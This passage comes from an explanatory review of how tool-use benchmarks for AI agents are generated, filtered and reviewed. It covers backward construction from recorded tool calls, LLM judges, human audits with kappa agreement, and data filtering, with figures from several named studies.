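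But the model could also write "Get Northgate's opening hours for Thursday, then get Harbour's, and compare the closing times." No visitor would put it like that, and the model being tested would have little left to work out.

Or the query might be "How much longer does Northgate stay open than Harbour on Thursday?" Northgate closes three hours later but also opens an hour earlier, so it is open four hours longer. Three hours and four hours are both reasonable answers, but the benchmark stores only one.

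"Which branch closes latest on Thursday?" is worse, because the stored answer could be false even though every call succeeded. That answer would be Northgate, but the model looked up only two branches, and a third may close later.

### How Firefly builds tasks from real tools

*Firefly* used backward construction on 993 tools from 240 MCP servers. The servers came from about 3,000 found on Smithery, of which roughly 900 offered any tools. A language model then screened out servers that were stateful, required a login, described their parameters poorly or did nothing useful.

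In an early pilot, a model picked tools at random. The output of one call was never usable as the input of the next, and almost every task was a single lookup. The researchers therefore built a graph of the tools. A language model judged whether one tool's output could serve as another's input and rated its confidence. In the library example, `find_book` would link to `get_opening_hours` because `find_book` returns branch names. The graph has about 83,000 links.

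Each exploration starts from a tool with at least two high-confidence links. In every round, the exploring model receives a random selection of tools that could follow the calls made so far. It can call several at once, continue a chain or combine earlier results, until it reaches its call limit or runs out of linked tools. The explorations produced 9,749 records, each listing the calls, their inputs and outputs, and which calls supplied inputs to others.

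A model then selects some of the calls in a record and writes a task around them. The task must include the details the calls need, and the answer comes from their outputs. The model also writes an answer template, a sentence with named blanks, so that a program can compare answers field by field.

One task is to find whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and how many years apart the registrations were. It requires two calls to a domain lookup tool, and the stored answer has four fields: amazon.com, 1994, 1997 and 3.

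An answer based on real tool responses can still be wrong, because the model may subtract, compare or copy values incorrectly. For example, the model had to calculate the difference of three years itself. The researchers nevertheless describe every answer as correct by construction because it records what real tools returned.

An LLM judge then checks each task against five criteria:

- **Verifiability:** someone can check the answer objectively.
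- **Well-specifiedness:** there is exactly one correct answer.
- **Interpretability:** the outputs are readable, not opaque IDs.
- **Realism:** the task scores at least 5 out of 10.
- **Difficulty calibration:** the stated difficulty matches the complexity of the calls.

A task that fails any of these is out. Of 9,275 candidates, 5,144 (55%) remained.

### What the human audit found

The audit mentioned earlier, of 50 accepted and 50 rejected tasks, also has results for each criterion that the reviewers used:

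| | Accepted by the judge | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear enough to write the calls | 84% | 64% |
| Only one defensible answer | 82% | 66% |
| Tool outputs support every answer field | 80% | 72% |
| All three | 78% | 38% |
| Average realism (1 to 5) | 4.50 | 4.28 |

The most surprising result is in the third row, where 10 of the 50 accepted tasks had an answer field that no tool output supported. If the answers were correct by construction, both figures in that row would be close to 100%. Some of the unsupported fields may still be true, because the reviewers also failed a field if its only support was a tool's input. The judge also seems bad at spotting unsupported fields, since the accepted and rejected groups differ by only four tasks on this criterion, which could easily be chance.

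The audit's rates, extrapolated to all 9,275 candidates, suggest that about 60% of the candidates were sound, compared with 78% of the tasks the judge kept. The judge would also have discarded about 1,570 sound tasks, or 28% of all the sound ones. This may overstate the judge's errors, since some of those tasks could have failed on difficulty or interpretability, which the reviewers didn't assess. All these estimates are rough because the reviewers checked only 50 tasks in each group.

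Faulty tasks also make the test scores harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44.5% of the 200 test tasks on a single attempt, and 57% at least once in 16 attempts. It never solved the other 86, although the exploring model, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already made the calls behind each one. At the audit's rate, about 44 of the 200 tasks would be faulty, which could explain up to about half of the 86 unsolved tasks.

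The tasks are still useful for training. Training on them raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 28.1% to 41.5% on the same test, and from 49.1% to 62.7% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, which come from a different source. Generating the dataset cost about $47,000, or $9 per accepted task.

### Checking the calls before any question exists

In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026) separate the two jobs more strictly by validating the whole series of calls, known as a trace, before any model writes a question.

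A language model first sorts the tools by function, such as matching a name to a record, retrieving data or analysing it. It also collects values that the tools can accept, mostly by sampling the underlying data. A model then writes an outline like "match, retrieve, analyse", and a program fills in real tools. For example, the resulting calls might find a company, fetch its financial statement and calculate its growth. The program skips any combination in which a tool needs an input that no earlier tool supplies, and then runs the calls.

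Of 3,203 traces, 2,587 (80.8%) passed. From each one, a model wrote three requests. The basic version names the operation and the items involved, the intermediate version leaves out some details, and the challenging version gives only a broad goal. For the library, they might be:

- **Basic:** "Compare Thursday's closing times at Northgate and Harbour."
- **Intermediate:** "Is Northgate or Harbour better for a late visit on Thursday?"
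- **Challenging:** "I finish work at six on Thursdays. Where can I return my books?"

All three share the same stored calls. But the last one doesn't mention either branch, so a model could correctly suggest a third.

Validation ensures that the calls run and fit together, but the requests are written afterwards, so it can't show that they match the calls. The same model writes the outline, validates the trace and writes the requests, so if it misunderstands a tool, the mistake may persist through every stage.

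The only quality scores for the requests come from another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which gave them an average of 9.85 out of 10 for clarity and 9.89 for naturalness. Toucan, a dataset that starts from the queries, scored 9.70 and 8.02. A third of the requests are vague on purpose, so the near-perfect clarity score suggests that the judge wasn't checking whether each request leads to a single answer, which a human reviewer would still need to check.

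Ouajdi and colleagues also trained small models on 1,000 of the requests. The model that finished most often, which has 9 billion parameters, gave a final answer to 86% of 200 test requests but matched only about 8% of the numbers in the reference answers. The scoring is strict because it compares numbers in the order they appear, so an extra date at the start can cause mismatches in all the numbers after it. The results also combine the three versions, so we can't tell how much the vague requests affected them.

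### A vague request with checkpoints

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) calls its method forward generation because it begins with a rough goal, but the request that the tested models see is written last.

One model reads the tool descriptions and suggests goals, with instructions never to invent file paths, IDs or web addresses. Another model tries to achieve each goal on live servers. If it succeeds, a model from a different family uses the record of the run to write a vague request without tool names and a list of checkpoints. Each checkpoint is something a successful run must do, such as calling one of several interchangeable tools or producing a certain value. Some tasks also list forbidden actions.

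The paper's worked example shows how this can go wrong. The request is to compare the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google, using "latest ticker information, most recent quarterly earnings, and one year of price history". The exploring model fetched all of that plus the annual balance sheets and income statements, and both became checkpoints. A model that retrieves only the three things listed will therefore fail, although "financial health" might suggest a balance sheet.

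A program tests the checkpoints against the original run and discards the task if that run would fail them. This should guarantee that each task has at least one run that passes it. But the team introduced the test partway through the project. When they later applied it to every task, it flagged 267 of the 1,845 released tasks, including 104 of the 750 they had used to compare models. Removing those 104 raised every model's score by about six points but left the ranking unchanged.

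Passing the test doesn't show that each checkpoint is necessary, so the researchers checked 100 tasks by hand. They judged 261 of 264 tool checkpoints to be necessary and grounded in a successful call. They were reviewing their own work and weren't blinded, and the worked example suggests that "necessary" is open to interpretation.

In a separate review, annotators judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct, which supports the decision to score checkpoints instead of answers. The 79% figure is close to *Firefly*'s 80%, although the two studies measured different things. In both, about a fifth of the answers were flawed even though the calls had succeeded.

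### Turning database questions into API calls

*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) builds tools to fit existing questions written by people. The questions come from BIRD, a benchmark that pairs each question with a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The SQL already runs, so the API calls only have to return the same result.

One question asks for Angela Sanders's major. A program breaks the question's SQL query into calls that filter a student club's members by first name, then by last name, and then retrieve the major. The calls and the SQL query both return "Business", so the item stays in the benchmark.

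The researchers built three versions of the benchmark:

| Version | Questions | Tools | Best score without repeated attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General tools for filtering, sorting and so on | 665 | 7 | 7% |
| More specific tools, including one for each data column | 651 | 1,256 | 16% |
| A dedicated tool for almost every question | 1,257 | 1,250 | 47% |

Letting the models see each result before choosing their next call raised the best scores to 15%, 17% and 50%. These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform. The questions are not impossible, since DeepSeek-V3 answered 40% of those in the first version by writing SQL directly, compared with 7% through the tools.

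This approach guarantees that a person asked the question and that the calls agree with the SQL. A reviewer still has to check whether the SQL answers the question, and often it doesn't. An expert review described in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) from a subset of BIRD's development set, which Elder and colleagues also used. In a random sample of 100 items from the full set, 48 needed correcting. The rate may differ in *Live API-Bench*, which leaves out the more complicated SQL.

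For instance, one question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest third lap, but doesn't specify the year. The SQL also sorts the lap times as text, which can put them in the wrong order. API calls that reproduced this SQL would return the same wrong answer and pass the check.

### Does the wording give away the tools?

A model that writes a query from a list of calls may just describe the calls. According to *EnvFactory* (2026), first drafts often lack the brevity and implicit reasoning of human language. *EnvFactory* therefore uses a model to replace explicit names with references to the context, leave out details that the reader can deduce, compress obvious steps and add related goals. In *ToolSpace* (2026), requests can't include tool names or the order of the calls.

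These changes make queries more natural but can make them ambiguous. *EnvFactory* adds some ambiguity on purpose when it rewrites queries. *ToolSpace* reruns the original calls and keeps a task only if they pass every check, but this doesn't test the new wording.

A better test is to have a model attempt the rewritten request. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) does this, but the model also gets guidance from the original run, which could help it get past an ambiguity that would otherwise confuse it.

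Kamiński and colleagues' results suggest that vague requests don't always reveal which tools are needed. For each of 150 tasks, they searched a catalogue of 1,168 tools for the eight whose names and descriptions best matched the request. Those eight included all the necessary tools for only 48% of the tasks. The search would have done much better if the requests had just paraphrased the tool descriptions.

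*Live API-Bench* has the opposite problem, because its tools can reveal the question. In the version with dedicated tools, one function returns zip codes for a given school district and charter school status. Few real APIs offer a function that matches a user's question so closely. When Elder and colleagues replaced the function names with meaningless ones, scores in this version fell by only about 3%, probably because the descriptions still explained each tool's purpose. Scores in the other two versions fell to nearly zero.

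### More than one right answer

Checkpoints are meant to accept any valid route, but they can accept only the alternatives that have been listed. In *DynamicMCPBench*, only 15.5% of the tool checkpoints accept more than one tool. The researchers checked that the listed alternatives were equivalent, but did not check whether any were missing.

The annotators reviewed one model's results and disagreed with the program on 230 of 461 verdicts that failed a run, but on only 26 of 514 that passed one. Kamiński and colleagues therefore treat their scores as lower bounds.

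*Firefly* and *DynamicMCPBench* both test models on stored responses, and a call that differs too much from the recorded calls returns an error. A model can therefore also fail because it tried a valid approach that the exploring model never used.

Using live tools would bring back API drift. When Kamiński and colleagues reran 246 recorded traces, only 33% of the completed calls returned the same result. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. So the answer obtained through backward construction can often be reached only in the stored copy.

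### What the exploring model never tried

*LOGIGEN* (2026) criticises backward construction for relying on "happy paths", in which everything works. Real tools also reject requests, and a good agent then has to explain the problem or find another way. Benchmarks built only from successful calls will rarely test this.

Builders do not have to discard every failure, though. They can turn an empty result, like the one for *Middlemarch* at Eastfield, into a query whose correct answer is "none", once they have confirmed that the branch and the book exist.

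Tasks can be harder than the exploring model could manage, because describing calls after making them is easier than working out which calls to make from a vague query. Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models, and for 31% of the tasks, none of them succeeded reliably, meaning three times out of three. Some of these tasks are unsolved because they are faulty. Tasks that failed the later check were 4.3 times as likely as the rest to go unsolved by every model.

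Tasks can also be easier for models from the same family as the exploring model. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks that models from its own family had helped to create, but 46.4% of the others. GPT-5.4 mini had a similar advantage, while MiniMax-M3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on their own families' tasks. The average advantage across all models was half a percentage point, and excluding each model's own-family tasks barely changed the ranking. Using several families to create the tasks probably helped limit the bias. *Firefly*'s tasks all come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, so any such bias would affect the whole dataset.

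*Live API-Bench* avoids these limits because people wrote its questions, but converting the questions to API calls introduces others. Only 665 of the 1,534 questions (43%) in BIRD's development set are in the version with general tools. The researchers left out SQL with nested queries or complicated conditions because there are several ways to break it into calls. All the questions are also lookups, since BIRD contains no SQL that changes data.

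## Human review of difficulty and correctness

Most benchmark builders have people review some of their queries before release, whether a model generated the queries or the calls first. A reviewer can accept a query, reject it, repair it or grade how hard it is. The first three depend on whether the query and its reference answer are correct, which is separate from difficulty. For example, "How late is Northgate open on Thursday?" is a good query, but we would learn little about current models from a benchmark full of similar ones.

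In *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, three PhD-level annotators reviewed 141 generated items, about 13% of the total. They checked whether the task description was complete and natural, whether the item's labels were right (for example, whether its calls run in parallel), and whether the reference calls came in a workable order. Their majority verdict matched the automated labels on 96.5% of the items.

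### How often reviewers agree

A percentage like that can be misleading when nearly every item gets the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers each call 90 of 100 queries feasible, and choose them at random. They would both say "feasible" about 81 times and both say "infeasible" about once, so they would agree on 82 queries without reading any of them. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

```
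kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two reviewers agree on 84 of 100 queries, and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had called only half the queries feasible, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

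In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), three annotators checked an LLM judge's verdicts on 100 responses and agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of the verdicts. But the third annotator's objections coincided with the others' hardly more often than expected by chance. The researchers therefore treat the exercise as a limited check, not proof that the judge is reliable.

Iskander and colleagues did the annotation themselves, and began by all rating the same 20 items from ToolBench's training set. They rated specificity and coherence from 1 to 3, and solvability as yes or no. A query is coherent if the requests within it belong together, though an incoherent query can still be feasible. One incoherent ToolBench query combines a request for details of every NBA player with a request for a Chuck Norris joke.

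The average kappa was 0.674 for specificity, which the paper calls "substantial" agreement, and 0.508 for coherence and 0.414 for solvability, which it calls "moderate". Solvability had the lowest agreement, which is surprising for a yes-or-no question, but lopsided labels may explain it. In the paper's sample of 50 ToolBench training items, nine were infeasible. If the 20 shared items had a similar mix, chance agreement would be about 70%, and a kappa of 0.414 would mean that two annotators typically agreed on 16 or 17 of the 20. One more agreement would raise a pair's kappa by about 0.17, so the differences between the three criteria don't mean much.

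On those 50 items, ChatGPT's error counts imply a kappa of about 0.67 with the human labels for solvability, which is higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. Both samples are too small to show that ChatGPT was the better judge. But after the shared items, each annotator labelled different ones, so many labels depended on one person's judgment, and some of ChatGPT's five "errors" may have been the annotator's mistakes.

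### Repairing ToolBench's test set

Five annotators reviewed the 674 ToolBench test queries. They found that 32.7% were unsolvable, 27.6% lacked specificity, and 21.5% lacked coherence. A query could have more than one of these faults.

Iskander and colleagues tried to repair faulty queries, because rejecting them all would have left very few and writing new ones would have cost much more. Annotators could rewrite a query fairly freely as long as it met all three criteria and kept the same number of requests. If it was unclear how to use the listed APIs at all, they discarded the query. They discarded 254 queries (37.7%), which left 420. Iskander and colleagues don't report how many of the 420 the annotators had rewritten. About 220 queries were unsolvable, so at least 34 of the discarded ones must have been solvable but had some other fault.

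In one example, the user is planning a family film night and wants some iconic films on YouTube, a playlist of film soundtracks, and the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. The first two requests are too vague for the available functions, and the third is unrelated to film night. In the repaired version, the user is learning to program and wants YouTube videos about C++, an MP3 of a particular video, and the same three version numbers.

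The new query is coherent and specific, and the APIs cover it, but only one of its three requests comes from the original, so it is more a new query for the same APIs than a correction. It also gives the video's address as "www.youtube.com/?123abc", which doesn't look like the address of a real video. Unless it stands in for a real one, the annotator has introduced the same fault that the query about the Riverside branch has. The repair process, as described, has no step for running the calls.

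A rewritten query needs the same checks as a new one. *DataSpace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse data, has a pool of 11 experts who can see each other's judgments only after committing to their own. When they repair a task, they must recheck the new version independently before discussing it again.

### More than four hours per task

For *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote and verified 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Each task took an average of 4.6 hours to write, check and document.

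The instructions for task writers call for tasks that need tools, take several steps, and have answers that will stay valid throughout the evaluation period. The wording must be natural and unambiguous without hinting at the solution. The writer also chooses the tools the model will see, about 15 on average, of which only about four are needed. Finally, the writer records a working series of calls and an answer fully supported by their outputs.

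Each task has a list of claims, which are separate facts that a correct answer should contain. An LLM judge gives a model full, half or no credit for each claim, and the model passes if it earns at least 75% of the available credit.

Quality control has five layers:

1. An expert runs the reference calls on the servers.
2. A specialist in the subject reviews the task for correctness and solvability.
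3. A second reviewer looks for tool or server names that have slipped into the request.
4. A language model checks that the claims are complete and consistent with the calls.
5. People audit a random sample.

The first layer is an execution check, so every released task should have been possible when someone ran it. Bandi and colleagues don't report how many reviewers took part, how often they agreed or how many tasks each layer rejected, so other teams can't tell which layers are worth including. The full instructions are proprietary, so those teams could copy only the outline of the process.

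The worked example shows how hard it is to remove ambiguity even with this much effort. The user asks for the abstract of a paper on advertising, then for the start date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" in a certain period. In the company's database, three campaigns tie for the highest rate, at 15%. Two of the five claims cover the paper, one covers the tie, and the other two require the start dates and localities of all three campaigns.

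Suppose a model finds the paper but describes only one campaign. It would probably get two points for the paper, none for the tie and half a point each for the date and locality, so it would fail with three points out of five, or 60%. The author may have included the tie on purpose, and a careful assistant should mention it. But the user asked about one campaign, and another reviewer might reasonably have sent the query back. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that some claims depend on one interpretation of an ambiguous request.

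### Sending only the failures to experts

Guo, Xu and colleagues used people more sparingly for *MCP-AgentBench*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its 600 queries, and people verified them afterwards. The paper doesn't say how many people did this, what instructions they had or how many queries they rejected. (The three people who spent a week choosing the servers were doing a different job.)

For the reference answers, a model attempted each query five times, and an LLM judge decided whether each attempt had succeeded. Queries with a pass rate below 20%, meaning those that failed all five attempts, went to human experts. An expert worked out what had gone wrong and revised the query, improved the model's answer, or wrote a new answer.

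This directs the experts to the queries most likely to have problems, but it depends on a judge that doesn't yet have a verified answer to compare with. Suppose a query is impossible, and the judge wrongly passes one answer in ten. The chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, so about 41% of such queries would never reach an expert. Guo, Xu and colleagues state that people checked the output of every stage, so someone may have looked at these queries, but they don't describe any detailed review of them.

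They do report how well people agreed on a related task, judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers as pass or fail. Three experts each spent about two and a half hours judging the same 60 answers. All three agreed on 52, with a kappa of 0.671 (using a version for more than two raters). Their majority verdict matched the benchmark's automated judge on 55, with a kappa of 0.734. This is decent evidence that the scoring works, but it doesn't show that the queries are sound.

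The 60 answers may also not have been typical of this model's answers. A kappa of 0.734 from 55 matches out of 60 implies chance agreement of about 69%, which would happen only if about four-fifths of the verdicts were passes or about four-fifths were fails. On the full benchmark, the automated judge passed only about half of the model's answers.

### What other builders report

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests how agents cope with unreliable tools, gives unusually complete figures for its human review. Five reviewers worked eight hours a day for 20 days, or 800 hours in total, examining each task's wording, tools, deliberate fault, reference answer and route to recovery. The benchmark kept 1,106 items, or 88.5% of the candidates, which implies about 1,250 candidates and an average of about 38 minutes of reviewer time for each.

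Two reviewers independently checked 200 of the items and initially agreed on 91.5%. If each accepted items at the overall rate of 88.5%, they would have agreed on about 80% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.58. That is respectable, but weaker agreement than the 91.5% suggests. Most of the other items had only one reviewer.

| Review | Reviewers | Agreement about the items | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---:|
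| ToolBench test set, by Iskander and colleagues | 5 | Kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 on 20 training items | 37.7% |
| *Beyond Function Calling* | 5 | 91.5% on 200 items | 11.5% |
| *MCP-Atlas*, by Bandi and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| *MCP-AgentBench*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues | Not reported for queries | Not reported for queries | Not reported |

A low rejection rate could mean that the queries were good or that the reviewers were lenient. The two rates in the table also aren't directly comparable, because ToolBench's queries had passed only basic rule-based checks before review, and its annotators fixed some faulty queries instead of rejecting them.

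The scoring method also determines what reviewers need to check. *MCPAgentBench* (2025), a different benchmark with a similar name, compares a model's calls with one stored solution, so its builders reviewed all 178 tasks to make sure each has only one solution. A query with two correct solutions would be a flaw there but not in *MCP-Atlas*, which scores only the final answer.

### What "difficult" can mean

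ToolScan's reviewers assessed difficulty without a published definition, and it matters which definition they had in mind. Suppose the library adds a third function, `find_ebook`, and a reviewer has to rank these two queries:

- **Query A:** "When do Northgate and Harbour open and close on Friday, Saturday and Sunday?"
- **Query B:** "I want to pick up *Middlemarch* on Thursday evening. Where should I go?"

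| Meaning of difficulty | Query A | Query B | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | Six | Two | A |
| Dependence between calls | None | The second call needs a branch from the first | B |
| Similar-looking tools | Only one tool gives opening hours | `find_ebook` resembles `find_book` | B |
| Vague wording | Names every branch and day | Names no branch, and "evening" is inexact | B |
| Failure rate of models | Unknown until someone tests it | Unknown until someone tests it | Either |

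Most builders want to know the failure rate, but it can't be used to separate hard queries from broken ones, because an impossible query fails every time and looks like the hardest in the set. Failure rates also go out of date, and current models would probably handle both of these queries easily.

*CallNavi* (Song, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) grades 729 questions by the structure of their calls. An easy question needs one call, a medium question needs several independent calls, and a hard question needs calls that depend on earlier responses. GPT-4o did worse at each harder level, choosing exactly the right functions for 97.8% of easy questions, 91.4% of medium ones and 61.1% of hard ones. When the arguments also had to be right, it scored 80.2%, 63.8% and 38.8%.

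The number and order of calls may not explain the whole drop, though. GPT-4o itself generated the easy questions, while people wrote the others. Song and colleagues also say the hard level includes ambiguous requests and incomplete details, so it combines two of the meanings in the table. Another model, Command-R, chose the right functions more often for medium questions (87.7%) than for easy ones (78.9%).

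*MCP-AgentBench* has a similar scheme with six categories. These are the average pass rates across the 17 combinations of model and calling method that Guo, Xu and colleagues tested:

| | One call | Independent calls | Dependent calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One server | 62% | 53% | 49% |
| Several servers | 57% | 36% | 38% |

Queries were harder when they involved several servers rather than one, or several calls rather than one. But among queries involving several servers, those with dependent calls were no harder than those with independent calls, and 11 of the 17 combinations did better on the dependent ones. Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in tool calling, did better on single-call queries with several servers (74%) than with one (61%). Guo, Xu and colleagues found that it often tried to answer the simpler queries from memory, and used the tools more reliably when a query looked complicated.

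A reviewer's own sense of difficulty may be an even worse guide. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people and models on general questions and found that models tended to do better on the subjects where people did worse (a rank correlation of −0.64 across 19 subcategories). The comparison is rough because the people and the models had different sets of questions, and the builders wrote all the candidate questions to make models fail. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that human and model difficulty on maths problems diverge further as models improve.

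Neither study involved tools, but both suggest caution about difficulty labels that come only from people. *AgencyBench* (2026) has four experts review the difficulty, description and setup of each of its 138 tasks, and revises a task until all four approve. Their approval shows that the experts agree about a task, but only test results can show whether models do worse on the tasks the experts consider hard.

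### A language model as the grader

Few builders could afford to have people grade a dataset the size of TOUCAN, which has 1.5 million records of agents using tools from 495 MCP servers. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, had Kimi-K2, an open model, rate the generated tasks instead. It saw the query, all the available tools and the tools the query was meant to need, and gave a score from 1 to 5 on each of six scales:

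| Scale | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of choosing tools | The query names the tools or makes them obvious | Choosing them takes extensive expertise |
| Uniqueness of the tools | Many other combinations would work as well | Only these tools, in this order, work well |
| Question quality | Unclear or badly constructed | Exceptionally clear and detailed |
| Realism | Contrived or implausible | Indistinguishable from a real request |
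| Verifiability | Needs extensive human judgment | Simple rules can check the answer |
| Stability | The answer changes with time or place | The answer never changes |

Difficulty here means only how hard it is to choose tools. Query A would get a low difficulty score despite its six calls, because only one tool gives opening hours. Reviewers can use the stability scale to flag a query about today's exchange rate before anyone stores an answer to it.

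None of the six scales measures whether the tools can fulfil the request. Xu and colleagues mostly check this in later stages, in which models attempt the tasks on real servers. A program removes attempts with failed calls, and another language model rates how completely each remaining attempt fulfils the request.

Their sample record shows why the later stages are necessary. The user asks to see the structure of a company policy document, change every "Q3 2024" to "Q1 2025" and add footnotes to the last three sections. Kimi-K2 gave this query 4 for quality, 5 for realism and 5 for stability, even though the query doesn't name or supply the document. The model that attempted the task used only one of the three intended tools, and its response scored 2 out of 5 for completeness. A human reviewer checking for specificity would probably have asked which document the user meant.

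The record's overall score for the query is 4.0, the unweighted average of the six ratings. A query gets a higher average for being harder as well as for being clearer, so filtering on the separate scales is safer. Xu and colleagues did this when they chose training data, keeping only tasks rated 5 for both quality and realism, and only attempts that used every intended tool.

To choose the grader, the paper compared several models' ratings with human ratings on 50 random tasks. GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 had the highest overall correlation with the human ratings, and Kimi-K2 became the grader because it was cheaper to run. The paper charts the correlations but doesn't report how many people rated the tasks or how well they agreed with each other.

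Correlation is also a lenient test for this purpose. It measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so a model that gives 3, 4 and 5 where people give 2, 3 and 4 correlates perfectly with them. With a cutoff of 5, that model would accept a task that people rated 4. A builder who uses a cutoff needs to know how often people and the model place a task on the same side of it.

Language models may also be poor judges of what they or other models will find hard. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was only −0.185. They answered 66.6% correctly in the quarter of cases they had rated easiest and 38.1% in the quarter they had rated hardest, so the ratings could pick out the hardest tasks but did little to distinguish the rest. Comparing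 the difficulty ratings with the real attempts in TOUCAN's records could show whether the same is true of choosing tools, but Xu and colleagues don't make this comparison.

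## What automated filters and human reviewers catch, miss and cost

A language model can check queries far faster than a human reviewer, but benchmark builders need to know which faults it misses and which valid queries it rejects. Iskander and colleagues had ChatGPT check two training sets and compared its results with their own labels. They then tested whether a model learned more from the items that passed.

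### Six criteria, and a better way to ask about them

Specificity, coherence and solvability cover only the query. A training item also contains the API calls that should answer it, so Iskander and colleagues added three criteria for the calls:

- **Parameter alignment:** the values match the query, with none missing or made up.
- **Sufficiency:** the calls cover everything the query asks for.
- **Minimality:** there are no unnecessary calls.

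One item fails on parameter alignment because the user asks about the weather in "a specific location" but the call looks up San Francisco.

They tested all six on the same 50 labelled items per dataset that they used for the solvability judge. When they asked ChatGPT whether a ToolBench query was specific, its F1 score was 0.43. (F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.) They then asked ChatGPT to extract the value of each required parameter instead, and to write "#missing" if the query didn't give one. A query failed if any value was missing. This change raised F1 to 0.76.

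The published scores fit only one set of whole numbers:

| Method | Caught, of 25 queries lacking a detail | Wrongly rejected, of 25 specific queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct question | 9 | 7 |
| Extraction | 21 | 9 |

Extraction helps because a query can sound complete while missing a value the API call needs. For example, "How late is my library open on Thursday?" doesn't name the branch, so a model that has to fill it in has nothing to write.

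Coherence also improved, from 0.48 to 0.69, when ChatGPT judged whether each sentence followed naturally from the one before. Parameter alignment improved less, from 0.70 to 0.74.

The combined filter rejects an item that fails any of the six criteria. Its precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.95 on the ToolBench sample look excellent partly because most of the items were faulty. The scores imply that the filter caught all but two of the 41 to 44 faulty items, but also rejected five of the six to nine sound ones. It kept three to six items, two of them faulty.

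ToolAlpaca's sample was cleaner. There the filter kept 15 items, three of them faulty, and rejected nine of the 21 sound ones.

### What the filter flagged in the full datasets

Iskander and colleagues then ran the filter on both training sets. These are the shares of items that failed:

| Criterion | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specificity | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Coherence | 22.1% | 4.1% |
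| Solvability | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Any query criterion | 47.3% | 27.2% |
| Parameter alignment | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Sufficiency | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Minimality | 45.1% | 15.9% |
| Any call criterion | 74.4% | 35.5% |
| Any of the six | 84.0% | 44.8% |

Most of the 84.0% comes from faults in the calls rather than from bad queries, and more than half of ToolBench's queries passed all three query criteria. The faults in the calls can't affect ToolBench's test set, which has no stored calls.

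The extraction method flagged 30 of the 50 sampled ToolBench items (60%) for missing details, but only 20.4% of the full dataset. This difference is unexplained and too large to be chance. Either the sample was unusual or the check worked differently at scale, so the error rates measured on the 50 items may not apply to the other 125,000.

### Training on the items that passed

To test whether filtering helped, Iskander and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on different selections from ToolBench. They also tried a cheaper filter, in-context evaluation (ICE), which shows the small model one training item as an example, asks it to write calls for seven fixed test queries, and scores the item by how close those calls are to the correct ones. An item that helps the model scores high even if a person would call the item incorrect.

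The test was the 420 ToolBench queries that annotators had kept or repaired:

| Training data | Items | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random selection | 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.31–0.39 |
| Lowest ICE scores | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.20–0.28 |
| Highest ICE scores | 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.47 |
| Passed the three query criteria | 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.44–0.53 |
| Passed all six criteria | 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.47–0.56 |
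| Passed all six, with high ICE scores | 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.49–0.58 |
| Original training set | 73,000 | 0.45 | 0.40–0.49 |

The best filtered set beat a random set of the same size by 19 points, and also beat the original set, which was seven times as large. Filtering on the query criteria alone accounted for 14 of those points. The later steps added so little that the differences could be due to chance.

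Selecting items had no clear benefit on ToolAlpaca. The best selection of 2,000 items gave a pass rate of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for a random 2,000 and 0.56 for all 4,200. With only 100 test queries, the intervals all overlap.

Even a filter that makes many mistakes can make a noisy training set much more useful. The set can lose most of its sound items and still have plenty left, and a few faulty ones do limited harm. Errors matter more in a benchmark of 200 queries, because each faulty item directly changes the score.

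The experiment also favoured the filter somewhat. Annotators had repaired the test queries to be specific, coherent and feasible, the same qualities the filter selects for. ChatGPT also both chose the training data and judged the answers. Iskander and colleagues didn't test whether filtering a benchmark makes its scores or rankings more accurate.

### SynAE's measure of validity

*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) provides measures for comparing a synthetic benchmark dataset with the real one it imitates. They cover validity (whether the calls or final answer accomplish the request), fidelity (how closely the data resemble the real set) and diversity.

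The validity rate is the share of items that an LLM judge accepts. The default judge is Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It must answer yes or no, and count partial success as no. On 100 human-labelled items, it had an F1 of 0.86 and a kappa of 0.61. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the F1 is for finding valid items or faulty ones, so a builder can't work out how many faulty items the judge would accept.

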